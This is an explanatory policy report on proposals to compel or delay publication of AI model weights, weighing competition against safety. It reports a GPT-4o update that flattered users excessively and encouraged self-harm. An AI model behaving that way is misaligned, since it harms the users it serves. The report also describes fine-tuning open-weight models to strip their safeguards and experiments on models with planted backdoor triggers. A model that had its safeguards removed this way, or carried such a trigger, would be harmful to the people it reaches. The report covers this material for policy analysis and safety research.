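# Requiring AI developers to publish model weights and training data after a delay: effects on competition and safety

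## Model weights, training data and what publishing them changes

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights. The company that trains a model normally decides who gets its weights. Some companies let anyone download them, and others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Several writers have proposed laws that would require companies to publish the weights, and in some versions the training data, either at release or after a set time. Supporters expect more competition and outside scrutiny, while opponents expect dangerous capabilities to reach people whom nobody can then stop. Both expectations depend on what companies would have to publish and what recipients could do with it.

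### What goes into a model

Developers make a model by running a program, called the training code, on a very large collection of text, images or other material, called the training data. The program gives the model a piece of the data, measures how far the model's prediction is from what the data contains, and adjusts the model's numbers so that the next prediction is slightly closer. After an enormous number of repetitions, the developer stops and keeps the numbers, which are called the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. A separate program, called the inference code, loads the weights and uses them to answer users' requests.

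The list of weights can be very long. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who receives the weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

Developers usually publish a model's weights together with its inference code. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely and without permission. They can keep confidential documents off other companies' servers, and examine and change the numbers inside the model while it works, but they cannot find out how the model came to be the way it is. James Landay, a computer scientist who helps run Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls such a release "open distribution"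 in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), because outsiders still cannot see what the developer trained the model on.

Users need powerful hardware to run the largest open-weight models themselves. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Serving or fine-tuning such models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. Many users will therefore rent a model from a hosting company. They are still better placed than the customers of a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights and a user turned away by one can try another.

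Training data alone doesn't give anyone a working model, but it lets outsiders check what went into one. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used public dataset, which would have been much harder to discover had the dataset been private. Someone with enough chips could also train a new model on the data. But developers filter and rank what they collect, often with the help of other models, so the raw data may not be enough without a record of that filtering.

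Training code alone shows how a model was trained. An engineer can study and improve the code and apply it to other data, but must supply the data and pay for the computing. For a rival company that already has both, the code may be worth more than the weights, because it would help with the next model as well as the current one.

A commercial AI product includes more than model weights and training data. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), filters that block harmful requests or answers, and software that connects the model to other tools. Two products with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently. A developer that published only its weights would release the model without most of these additions, and anyone who also received the filters could leave them switched off.

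### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code. In the table, "reproduce" means training an equivalent model from scratch, which is harder than copying existing weights.

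| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it? | The developer and its licensed hosts; customers send in requests | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Who can inspect it? | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Anyone can examine the weights; the data stays private | Anyone can examine weights, data and code |
| Who can alter it? | The developer; customers only where it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware |
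| Who can reproduce it? | The developer | The developer | Anyone who can pay for the training run |
| Who can cut off a user? | The developer or host | Nobody, if the user has a copy; a host can refuse its own customers | Nobody, if the user has a copy; a host can refuse its own customers |

Most of the well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) find in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that fully open models usually get less attention and use than the big companies' releases. Their examples of fully open models are those of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and Boltz-1, which a health research group at MIT released with its training data.

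Companies often call open-weight models "open source", a term that can mislead anyone drafting a law. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold the data itself, as they may under disclosure laws that require only a summary. A law requiring models to be "open source" in this sense would therefore compel less disclosure than one requiring them to be fully open, data included. Smith and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether the definition should require the data. One side argues that training data is AI's equivalent of source code, since the weights derive from it. The other points to privacy, licensing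 and consent, which can make full release unlawful or unfair to the people in the data.

The table describes what people can do, which may be more than the licence allows. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and it bans certain uses. Such bans can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

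### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It uses the same cycle of predicting, comparing and adjusting, but costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Developers use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to drafting legal documents, for example. It can also strip out safeguards. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights, so further training on examples of compliance can wear it away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, and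 that developers can only make this harder. Users can also weaken a model's refusals without noticing, by training it on a harmless dataset. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the customer works through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor the job and stop it.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. An engineer sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and trains the student on them. The student has its own weights but gains some of the teacher's ability. Since the engineer needs only the answers, a rival can try this on a closed model by signing up as a customer. The developer can defend against this by looking for suspicious traffic, limiting the number of requests and closing accounts. Publishing the weights removes that defence, because anyone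 can then run the teacher privately and collect as many answers as their hardware can produce. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. Distillation also complicates the case for a publication law, because competitors may gain part of a closed model's ability long before the publication deadline.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A company that hosts its own model can correct its mistakes. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy.

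Two releases by OpenAI in 2025 show how publishing weights limits a developer's ability to correct a fault. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it. Hugging Face could have taken the files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards such removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy.

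Governments also lose the power to cut off access to a model once its weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. An equivalent order against an open-weight model could have stopped the developer's own service and perhaps the official downloads, but copies already on private machines would have kept working.

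People disagree about whether anyone should be able to shut off a model in this way. Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed, which it understood to be behind the order, had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Landay cites the shutdown as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, with users caught in the middle. Both sides agree that publishing a model is irreversible. As Tse and colleagues put it, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting delays some research and products and prevents others, but a developer that has waited too long can still publish.

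### Publication deadlines and waiting periods

A law can restrict when a developer publishes a model by setting a deadline or a waiting period. A publication deadline requires the developer to publish the model within a set time after releasing it. If the deadline is twelve months, the developer may publish on the first day and must do so by the end of the year. A waiting period forbids publication until a set time after the developer finishes or discloses the model. If the period is twelve months, the developer may not publish during the first year and may keep the model closed indefinitely after that. The two rules are easy to confuse because both put a number of months between a model's debut and its publication, but they have opposite effects.

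A law could contain both. Suppose that a developer finishes a model on date *f* and releases it to customers on date *r*, and that the law sets a waiting period *W*, which starts when the model is finished, and a deadline *D*, which starts at release. The publication date *p* must then satisfy

*f* + *W* ≤ *p* ≤ *r* + *D*.

If the waiting period is six months from completion and the deadline is twelve months from release, a developer that finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April could lawfully publish its weights at any time from 1 July to 1 April of the following year. The two rules never conflict as long as the waiting period is no longer than the deadline, because a developer cannot release a model before finishing it.

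The law needs to define when each delay starts as carefully as how long it lasts. "Release" here means making a model available to users, which can happen before its weights are published. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by 27 October 2026, eight days before Moonshot AI published the weights. If the delay runs from release, it never starts for a model that a company uses only internally. Unless the law also covers internal use, it gives a developer some reason never to release a very valuable model.

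A publication deadline forces an irreversible step on a date that legislators chose before anyone knew what the model could do. If they later decide the date was too early, changing it will affect only models that are still unpublished. After a waiting period, by contrast, the developer may publish the model but doesn't have to. In the meantime, it can try out partial access. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it lets a developer see unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. Either rule could cover the weights alone or also include the training data and code.

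### The position in late 2026

The strongest models that the public can use are closed and American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In the October 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compares the leading models on the same firm's scale for tracking progress over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released. An American publication deadline would therefore mainly affect the leading companies, whose closest Chinese competitors already publish weights without one.

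## The case for compelling publication

People who want to force companies to publish their closed models have very different aims. Some hope to slow the leading companies, some want outsiders to be able to develop and test safety methods, and some ChatGPT users want a discontinued model back. No bill appears to require companies to publish a frontier model's weights, either immediately or after a fixed term. The case for such a requirement comes from an open letter, a position paper, a handful of petitions, and arguments that lawyers first made about other industries.

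### Same-day publication as a brake

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure in the San Francisco Bay Area, replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). Gold accepts that Amodei is sincere but asks for a different law.

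Under Gold's rule, any model that a company offers to the public "has to be released as open weights" on the day it comes out, with no delay. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Fable, and OpenAI those of Astra. Models kept for research or internal use would be exempt, though governments could still get access to them.

Gold's main argument is that complex regulation ends up protecting the leading AI companies it is meant to restrain. Embedded evaluators, limits based on computing power and permission for competitors to coordinate all require technical detail, and Gold thinks only the leading companies understand it well enough to draft the law. The law also keeps growing, because "every incident adds a rule and no rule ever gets removed". Large companies can afford the lawyers and compliance staff, but each new requirement makes it harder for anyone else to catch up. Gold tells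 Amodei that a one-sentence publication rule has "nothing in it to game or dodge, even for you". It gives the leading companies much less to shape, and anyone can check whether the weights are online.

Other critics also worry about capture. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), some, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. But they are objecting to obstacles to publishing, which supports letting developers choose whether to publish at least as much as it supports compelling them to.

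Gold also overstates the point, since governments do remove rules. President Trump, for example, revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The law would also soon need more than one sentence, because someone would have to decide whether a model sold to fifty approved customers counts as public, and the exemption for internal models gives companies an obvious way to keep their best work closed.

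The letter is vaguer about how publication would slow developers down. It mentions a "real sacrifice" for Anthropic, and publication would probably slow developers by reducing their income. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay on AI policy, explains that companies earn back a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Same-day publication would remove most of that advantage. Any company with enough chips could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and investors would have less reason to fund the next one.

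This is plausible, but companies that already publish their weights are evidence against the strong version. Moonshot AI publishes its weights and still trails the closed leaders by only about three months. It may be cheaper to follow than to lead, though, so Gold's law could still harm Anthropic and OpenAI more.

Compelled publication would give every follower the leaders' newest model. The frontier might slow down while everyone behind it sped up. That would improve safety only if the main danger comes from the single best model, rather than from the number of people who have one nearly as good. Gold's letter does not discuss misuse. Axios reports that Amodei objects to open weights because the developer loses control of the model. Supporters see that loss of control as the purpose of publishing.

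### A small public model for each large one

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), all four of whom work at the company Martian, ask for much less in *Position*. They would let developers keep their frontier models closed but require them to publish a small "analog model" alongside each one. The developer would train the analog on the same data and with the same objectives as the large model, using the same or a similar design, and then distil the large model into it. Outside researchers could study the analog and use it to develop safety methods, which the developer could then apply to the full model. Upadhyay and colleagues offer this as an answer to the complaint that safety rules hold back innovation, and they blame that complaint for the defeat of several earlier proposals.

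The analog must have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, that is 14 billion to 140 billion. The range is wide so that readers cannot infer the original's size from the analog's. For example, a 14-billion-parameter analog could belong to a model with anywhere from 280 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

The developer would have to publish the analog within one to three months of deploying the frontier model. The proposal also mentions "enforced lag periods" for safety checks, so it seems to include a short waiting period as well as a deadline, much as security researchers wait before publishing a software flaw. Before release, the developer would also have to check that the analog does not help people misuse the large model or extract its capabilities.

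The developer would publish the analog's weights, a description of its design and intended uses, a general account of its training data, and the training or distillation scripts or equivalent documentation. The data would stay private. The licence would have to be permissive, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use and alter the model. Upadhyay and colleagues would also allow bans on military or surveillance use that did not obstruct research. Neither licence contains such a ban, so a developer that wanted one would have to write its own terms.

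The proposal relies on the Export Control Reform Act in the United States and the transparency rules of the AI Act in the European Union for enforcement. Regulators could fine developers, suspend their future releases or publicise their failure to comply. Developers would file reports, which national AI safety institutes could audit. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory from the second for models above a set threshold. The American legal basis looks weak, because export controls exist to keep technology away from certain foreign recipients, and it is hard to see how they would support an order to put a model online for everyone.

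Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the analog from scratch | $70,053 |
| Distilling the frontier model into it | $12,290 |
| Safety training | $8,603 |
| Hosting the files for three years | $1,813 |

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that training a small analog of a frontier model would cost about 0.1% as much as training the original, or 0.2% if staff costs double the total. Both figures are probably too low. The estimate follows the procedure of a project that trained a small model for about $100,000, but the proposed rule would require training the analog on the frontier model's own data. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that, with the data held constant, cost should rise in proportion to size. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would then cost roughly 0.5% to 5% as much to train as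 the original. If the original cost $200 million, the analog would cost between $1 million and $10 million, less whatever the developer saved by reusing its equipment and prepared data. A company that can afford the original can afford that, so the higher cost is not a reason to reject the proposal.

### Whether safety methods carry over to larger models

A more serious question is whether safety methods that work on the analog will work on the full model. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors. These are lists of numbers that researchers add to a running model's internal signals to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, such as towards refusing a request.

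In one set of experiments, Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, and others used models with a planted back door, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. They found a steering vector that almost eliminated the behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used a small neural network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger had worked nearly every time in the larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time with the translated vector. Vectors made specially for the larger models did at most two percentage points better. Across seven behaviours, including toxicity, flattery and refusal, the translated vectors usually came within 5% to 10% of the specially made ones.

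Lee and others compared how models of different sizes represent individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The representations correlated above 0.9 across models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and a simple formula could translate a steering vector from one model to another. Seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters had much the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter version as that model's own vectors. In the older GPT-2 family, a vector against toxic language cut toxicity by the same 20% to 25% after the researchers moved it to the next size up. Each set of experiments cost less than $80 in computing time.

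These are good results for so little money, but they do not show that safety methods "reliably transfer" to frontier models. The larger model in these steering tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, so none of the tests covers even the smallest gap the rule would allow. The token comparison spans a wide enough range, but it measures only how similar the models are, and Upadhyay and colleagues report no steering of the 70-billion-parameter model. They expect a method found at 1 billion parameters to keep working at 70 billion or even 700 billion, because models seem to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, a reasonable prediction that still needs to be tested.

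The experiments also started from known faults that both models shared. Outside researchers would often want to find unknown faults, and a dangerous ability that appears only at full size won't be in the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the research on transfer as still young. Translating a steering vector also requires measurements from both models, and outsiders would have only the analog. The developer would have to do the translation itself, which the proposal doesn't require.

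The proposal also needs the analog to be faithful enough for safety research but too weak to compete with the original or help anyone misuse it. To argue that an analog can be faithful, Upadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that distillation can shrink very large models with less than a 2% loss of capability. If analogs lost that little, they would be serious commercial rivals to the original and carry most of its risks.

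Their real-world example is Meta's Llama series, which they credit with more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies. They report that several of the resulting methods later worked on closed models. But the Llama models were Meta's leading models at the time, not smaller versions of closed models, so the example is better evidence for publishing full models than for publishing analogs.

Researchers rarely have a small model with a documented relationship to a closed frontier model, and an analog would still give them one. That seems worth a few million dollars per model, as long as nobody treats a failure to find problems in the analog as proof that the large model is safe.

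### Breaking up concentrated power

Supporters of compelled publication often say that a few companies have too much power over AI. Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the legal version of this argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear all the time, but most depend on a few companies in the lower layers, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. A company that operates in several layers can favour its own products, copy its customers' ideas or charge its rivals more. Narechania and Sitaraman expect this to raise prices and discourage new firms. They also worry about the political influence of very rich companies and about depending on a single supplier for something essential.

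Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that shape the market in advance, because antitrust cases take years and American courts have made them hard to win. One antitrust principle, the essential-facilities doctrine, does come close to compelled sharing. It requires a monopolist to give competitors reasonable access to a facility they cannot feasibly duplicate, if it has refused them access and could feasibly provide it. They think that cloud infrastructure, data and large general-purpose models could qualify. But the US Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it warned that forced sharing may reduce the incentive to invest. Even a rival that won such a case might get only the right to use the model through its owner's service, without receiving the weights.

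Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, much as Congress in 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. They also propose requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms, making it easier to switch between providers, and creating publicly owned computing and user-owned cooperatives. They do not ask for publication, and a developer could comply with an equal-terms rule while keeping its weights secret.

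Open models may not end market concentration, because anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips and data centres, and a few companies dominate those markets. Amazon built its own commercial service based on the open-source database MongoDB, and Google used the open-source Android system to become one of only two serious suppliers of mobile operating systems. If the law required Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their models, some of their income might move to the large cloud companies.

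A supporter of publication can accept most of this and still prefer publication to equal-access rules. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that equal treatment is hard to police, because regulators have to keep watching prices and business practices. Publication happens once, and customers can then choose between hosts without a regulator's help. The best answer to both objections may be to combine publication with rules for the cloud companies. Economic evidence is needed to determine whether publication alone would lower prices or bring in new firms.

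Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason for compulsion that concerns technology in general. In ForkLog's summary, he argues that ideas once spread without much help, as specialists changed employers and companies took apart their competitors' products, but that proprietary systems and automation have weakened this process. His answer is to "mandate more diffusion", according to CryptoNewz's *Ethereum's Buterin reveals how to fight soulless centralization*. One of his examples is a tool that plugs into a platform without the platform owner's permission.

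### The patent bargain

A company that expects to lose its work immediately may decide not to do it. Patent law addresses this by giving inventors the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing, if they describe it well enough for a skilled person to make it. A commenter on the technology site LWN suggests a similar exchange for AI models, in which a company would fully disclose how it made a model and receive temporary protection for the result. Upadhyay and colleagues draw a comparison with generic drugs. They say the Hatch-Waxman Act makes drug companies disclose formulas and trial results so that others can produce the drug once the patent has expired.

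A publication deadline of a year or two would also let the developer keep the lead that pays for the model, while giving everyone else the model later. The comparison with generic drugs supports this kind of deadline better than it supports weaker analog models, because a generic manufacturer sells the same medicine as the original.

But the patent bargain fits model weights badly. An inventor discloses the invention early, and the patent then stops others from copying it. Under a publication deadline, a developer would keep its weights secret at first and have no protection once they were published. The developer would gain nothing, because it can already keep its weights secret for as long as it likes. To make this a bargain, the law would have to give the developer something in return, such as a year's exclusive right to sell access to the published model. That would protect its income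 from competitors who obey the law, but anyone willing to break the law could misuse the model as soon as it was published.

A patent explains how to make an invention, while model weights are only the finished product, so the principle behind patents is a better argument for publishing training methods than for publishing weights.

The usual 20-year patent term is also far too long. If a company recovers much of its costs within months and open-weight competitors are about three months behind, a model published that late would be of only historical interest. Even a one-year deadline would leave most of the profitable period intact, which makes it easier for companies to accept but much less useful to someone like Gold, who wants to remove the reward for racing ahead.

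US patent law also makes an exception that lets the government order an inventor to keep an application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Gold's rule has no such exception, although a legislator could easily add one.

### Bills and petitions

The closest thing to a publication rule in Congress is an incentive to publish. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) would make developers disclose facts about their models, such as the computing power used to train and run them, but it exempts fully open-source models. Few companies would release a frontier model just to avoid these disclosures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

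Other proposals treat weights as something to guard. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", along with loss of control of the model. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) describes what is apparently the same bill, which would require outside audits and let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. Senate negotiators also want the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty to publish on the day of release would undercut both powers, because publication can't be undone.

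Public demand for publication has centred on one retired model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI first withdrew it from ChatGPT in 2025, users protested and the company restored it within a day. OpenAI withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said the remaining access, for business and education customers, would end on 3 April.

Several groups then asked for the weights. The #keep4o community demanded the text-only weights, renewed access in ChatGPT and a public apology. The petition *Save GPT-4o* asked for the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, while *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* asked for the final versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 under a permissive licence. *Open Source GPT-4o* was written on behalf of neurodivergent, grieving and other users who relied on the model for emotional support. An update to that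 petition, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), reported 1,234 signatures on the day after the withdrawal and cited as a precedent the 2024 publication of Grok-1's weights by Elon Musk's company xAI.

Many more people signed to get the model back. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) puts the number at more than 20,000, but they were asking for restored access, which OpenAI could have provided without publishing anything. All these petitions are addressed to the company, and none proposes a law.

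Retirement is a sensible trigger for a publication rule, and in some ways a better one than a fixed number of months. The developer has stopped selling the model, so it loses less by publishing it, and users have a clear reason to want a copy. The model may still have commercial value, however. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's voice feature when it retired GPT-4o, and says the feature uses a similar base model. Old models can also have faults. OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it could not withdraw the model once the weights were published. A law would also need to define retirement, or a company could avoid publishing by keeping one expensive, little-used version on sale.

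The table sets the proposals side by side, including those that stop short of a duty to publish.

| Proposal | What is published | When | By whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Full weights | On the day of public release | Any company offering a model to the public | Slow frontier development without rules that protect incumbents |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Weights of a model 0.5% to 5% of the size, with documentation | Within one to three months of deployment | Developers of frontier models | Let outsiders develop safety methods |
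| Patent-style bargain, from a comment on LWN | How the developer made the model | In return for a limited period of protection | Developers seeking protection | Spread knowledge while rewarding investment |
| GPT-4o petitions | Weights, in some versions text-only | After retirement | OpenAI, by choice | Keep a valued model available |
| *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* | A fully open-source model | No date set | Developers that want the exemption | Relief from disclosure rules |
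| Narechania and Sitaraman | Nothing; customers get access on equal terms | No date set | Companies that control models, data, chips or cloud computing | Limit concentrated power |

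## The case for a waiting period before publication

Some AI safety researchers think a delay could make publication safe. They would let developers publish even powerful models, but only after everyone else has had time to prepare. They don't propose to make anyone publish, unlike supporters of compelled publication, who mostly see delay as a drawback.

### Marks's four steps

AI safety researcher Sam Marks (2023), in *Thoughts on open source AI*, argued against colleagues who simply wanted to ban the publication of powerful models. A model that is dangerous today may be harmless once the world has better defences. Marks doubted that GPT-5's weights would still be a catastrophic risk in 2100, with a trustworthy superintelligence helping people to colonise Mars. A developer that wanted to publish a model would instead go through four steps:

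1. Testers find out what serious new harms publication would make possible. They need at least the tools that users will have, including fine-tuning, add-on software and access to the best closed model.
2. The testers or the developer disclose those harms to whoever needs to know.
3. The developer works with governments and companies to put defences in place.
4. Once someone has certified that the defences are good enough, the developer may publish.

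If the tests show that the model can tailor fraudulent emails to each victim as well as a human expert could, but for far more people, someone would have to release a free tool that reliably detects such emails. If the model could guide an untrained person through making a new pathogen, the government might shut down the DNA suppliers that don't check their orders, or force them to screen orders with a closed model. Marks thinks such defences are worth building anyway, because someone may publish a dangerous model illegally.

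Marks thought Llama 2 enabled no significant new harms, so Meta could have published it right after testing. At the other extreme, a developer could never publish a model that taught people to turn rocks and air into a black hole.

Marks's proposal is only a rough outline of a law. Marks leaves open who would run the tests, receive the results and certify the defences, and suggests only tentatively that a developer who published early might be liable for any resulting harm. Marks had spent about 15 hours on the idea and only half endorsed it.

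### Responsible disclosure

The protocol is modeled on responsible disclosure, a custom in computer security. A researcher who publishes a flaw in widely used software helps criminals exploit it, but keeping quiet leaves the flaw in place until a criminal finds it. The researcher therefore first tells the people who can fix the flaw, gives them a set time to do so, and then publishes the details. The time limit gives them a reason to hurry, and publication helps other researchers find similar flaws.

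Marks's example is SHA-1, a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Programs compare these strings to check that nobody has altered a file. The check fails if someone can produce a collision, which is two different files with the same string. Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017) presented two such PDFs, which Google and a Dutch research institute had made after nine quintillion SHA-1 computations. A fraudster could use the same method to swap one insurance contract for another with very different terms. Google released the two files immediately but waited 90 days before releasing the code for making more. In the meantime, it protected Gmail users and gave the public a free detection tool.

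An AI developer following this example would announce what its model could do, keep the weights private and help build the defences. But a software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, while a single model might threaten email users, hospitals and DNA suppliers at once. Marks would therefore make the developer responsible for part of the defence.

Biology may be a better comparison for some dangers. Marks cites Jeff Kaufman's observation that biosecurity researchers discourage open discussion of vulnerabilities, partly because they can be hard to patch. Kevin Esvelt told nobody about his idea for a gene drive, which spreads an engineered gene through a wild population, until he was sure it favoured defence. For a model that could help make pathogens, even the disclosure step might have to be confidential.

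AI is also making the security custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a software flaw harder to defend. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that the 90-day window rests on outdated assumptions, including that whoever found a flaw is probably the only person who has. A waiting period for models has a similar weakness, since another developer may publish an equally capable model before the period ends.

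### A trusted model two years ahead

Marks also imagines a world in which the best open-weight model is always two years behind the best closed one. Companies throughout the economy use the closed model to watch for attacks, and it catches any serious ones attempted with the open-weight model. Publication is safe in this world as long as the closed model is trustworthy and people use it well.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so permanent restrictions become more invasive and less effective over time. Toner prefers a modest delay, and many of the preparations she suggests don't need AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment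 and training the operators of critical infrastructure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm a capability does after it spreads. These preparations matter because a closed model that can detect an attack protects a hospital only if the hospital has installed it.

The actual buffer is now much shorter than two years. The best open-weight model trails the closed leaders by about three months on a general measure, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. One reply to Marks pointed out that the buffer could also shrink if closed developers paused for safety reasons while others carried on. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports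 that Anthropic has just postponed a release in this way. A six-week delay takes up half of a three-month lag, although defenders lose less if they get the model early.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues against restricting publication in advance. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months, enough time for people to learn of dangers from trustworthy closed models and use them to prepare. It also predicts that politicians will ignore warnings but react strongly to the first small disaster, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that would not start with one. The essay concedes that bioterrorism may be such a danger, because attacks are so rare that AI could go from slightly to enormously useful to an attacker without a small attack in between. That makes a waiting period easier to justify for biological weapons than for ordinary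 hacking.

### Ngo's fixed period

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, adapted Marks's idea in July 2024. He starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has driven decades of technical progress and helped researchers study the inside of AI models. In the long term, he fears that AI will help people invent new weapons faster than others can defend against them. Engineers can strengthen infrastructure, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. Ngo worries less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions.

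Ngo thinks open models should ideally stay a year or two behind the frontier, as they seemed to be doing in 2024 without any rule. If they looked likely to catch up, Ngo would mandate a disclosure period before the weights were released, so that other people could first build the new model into their defences, perhaps through the developer's own service.

Marks imagines a world in which defenders use a stronger closed model to guard against misuse of open ones. Once open models have caught up, defenders have no stronger model and must use the new model to guard against its own future misuse. Marks accepts that the four steps then amount to a ban on any model that can do serious new harm that it can't also reliably prevent.

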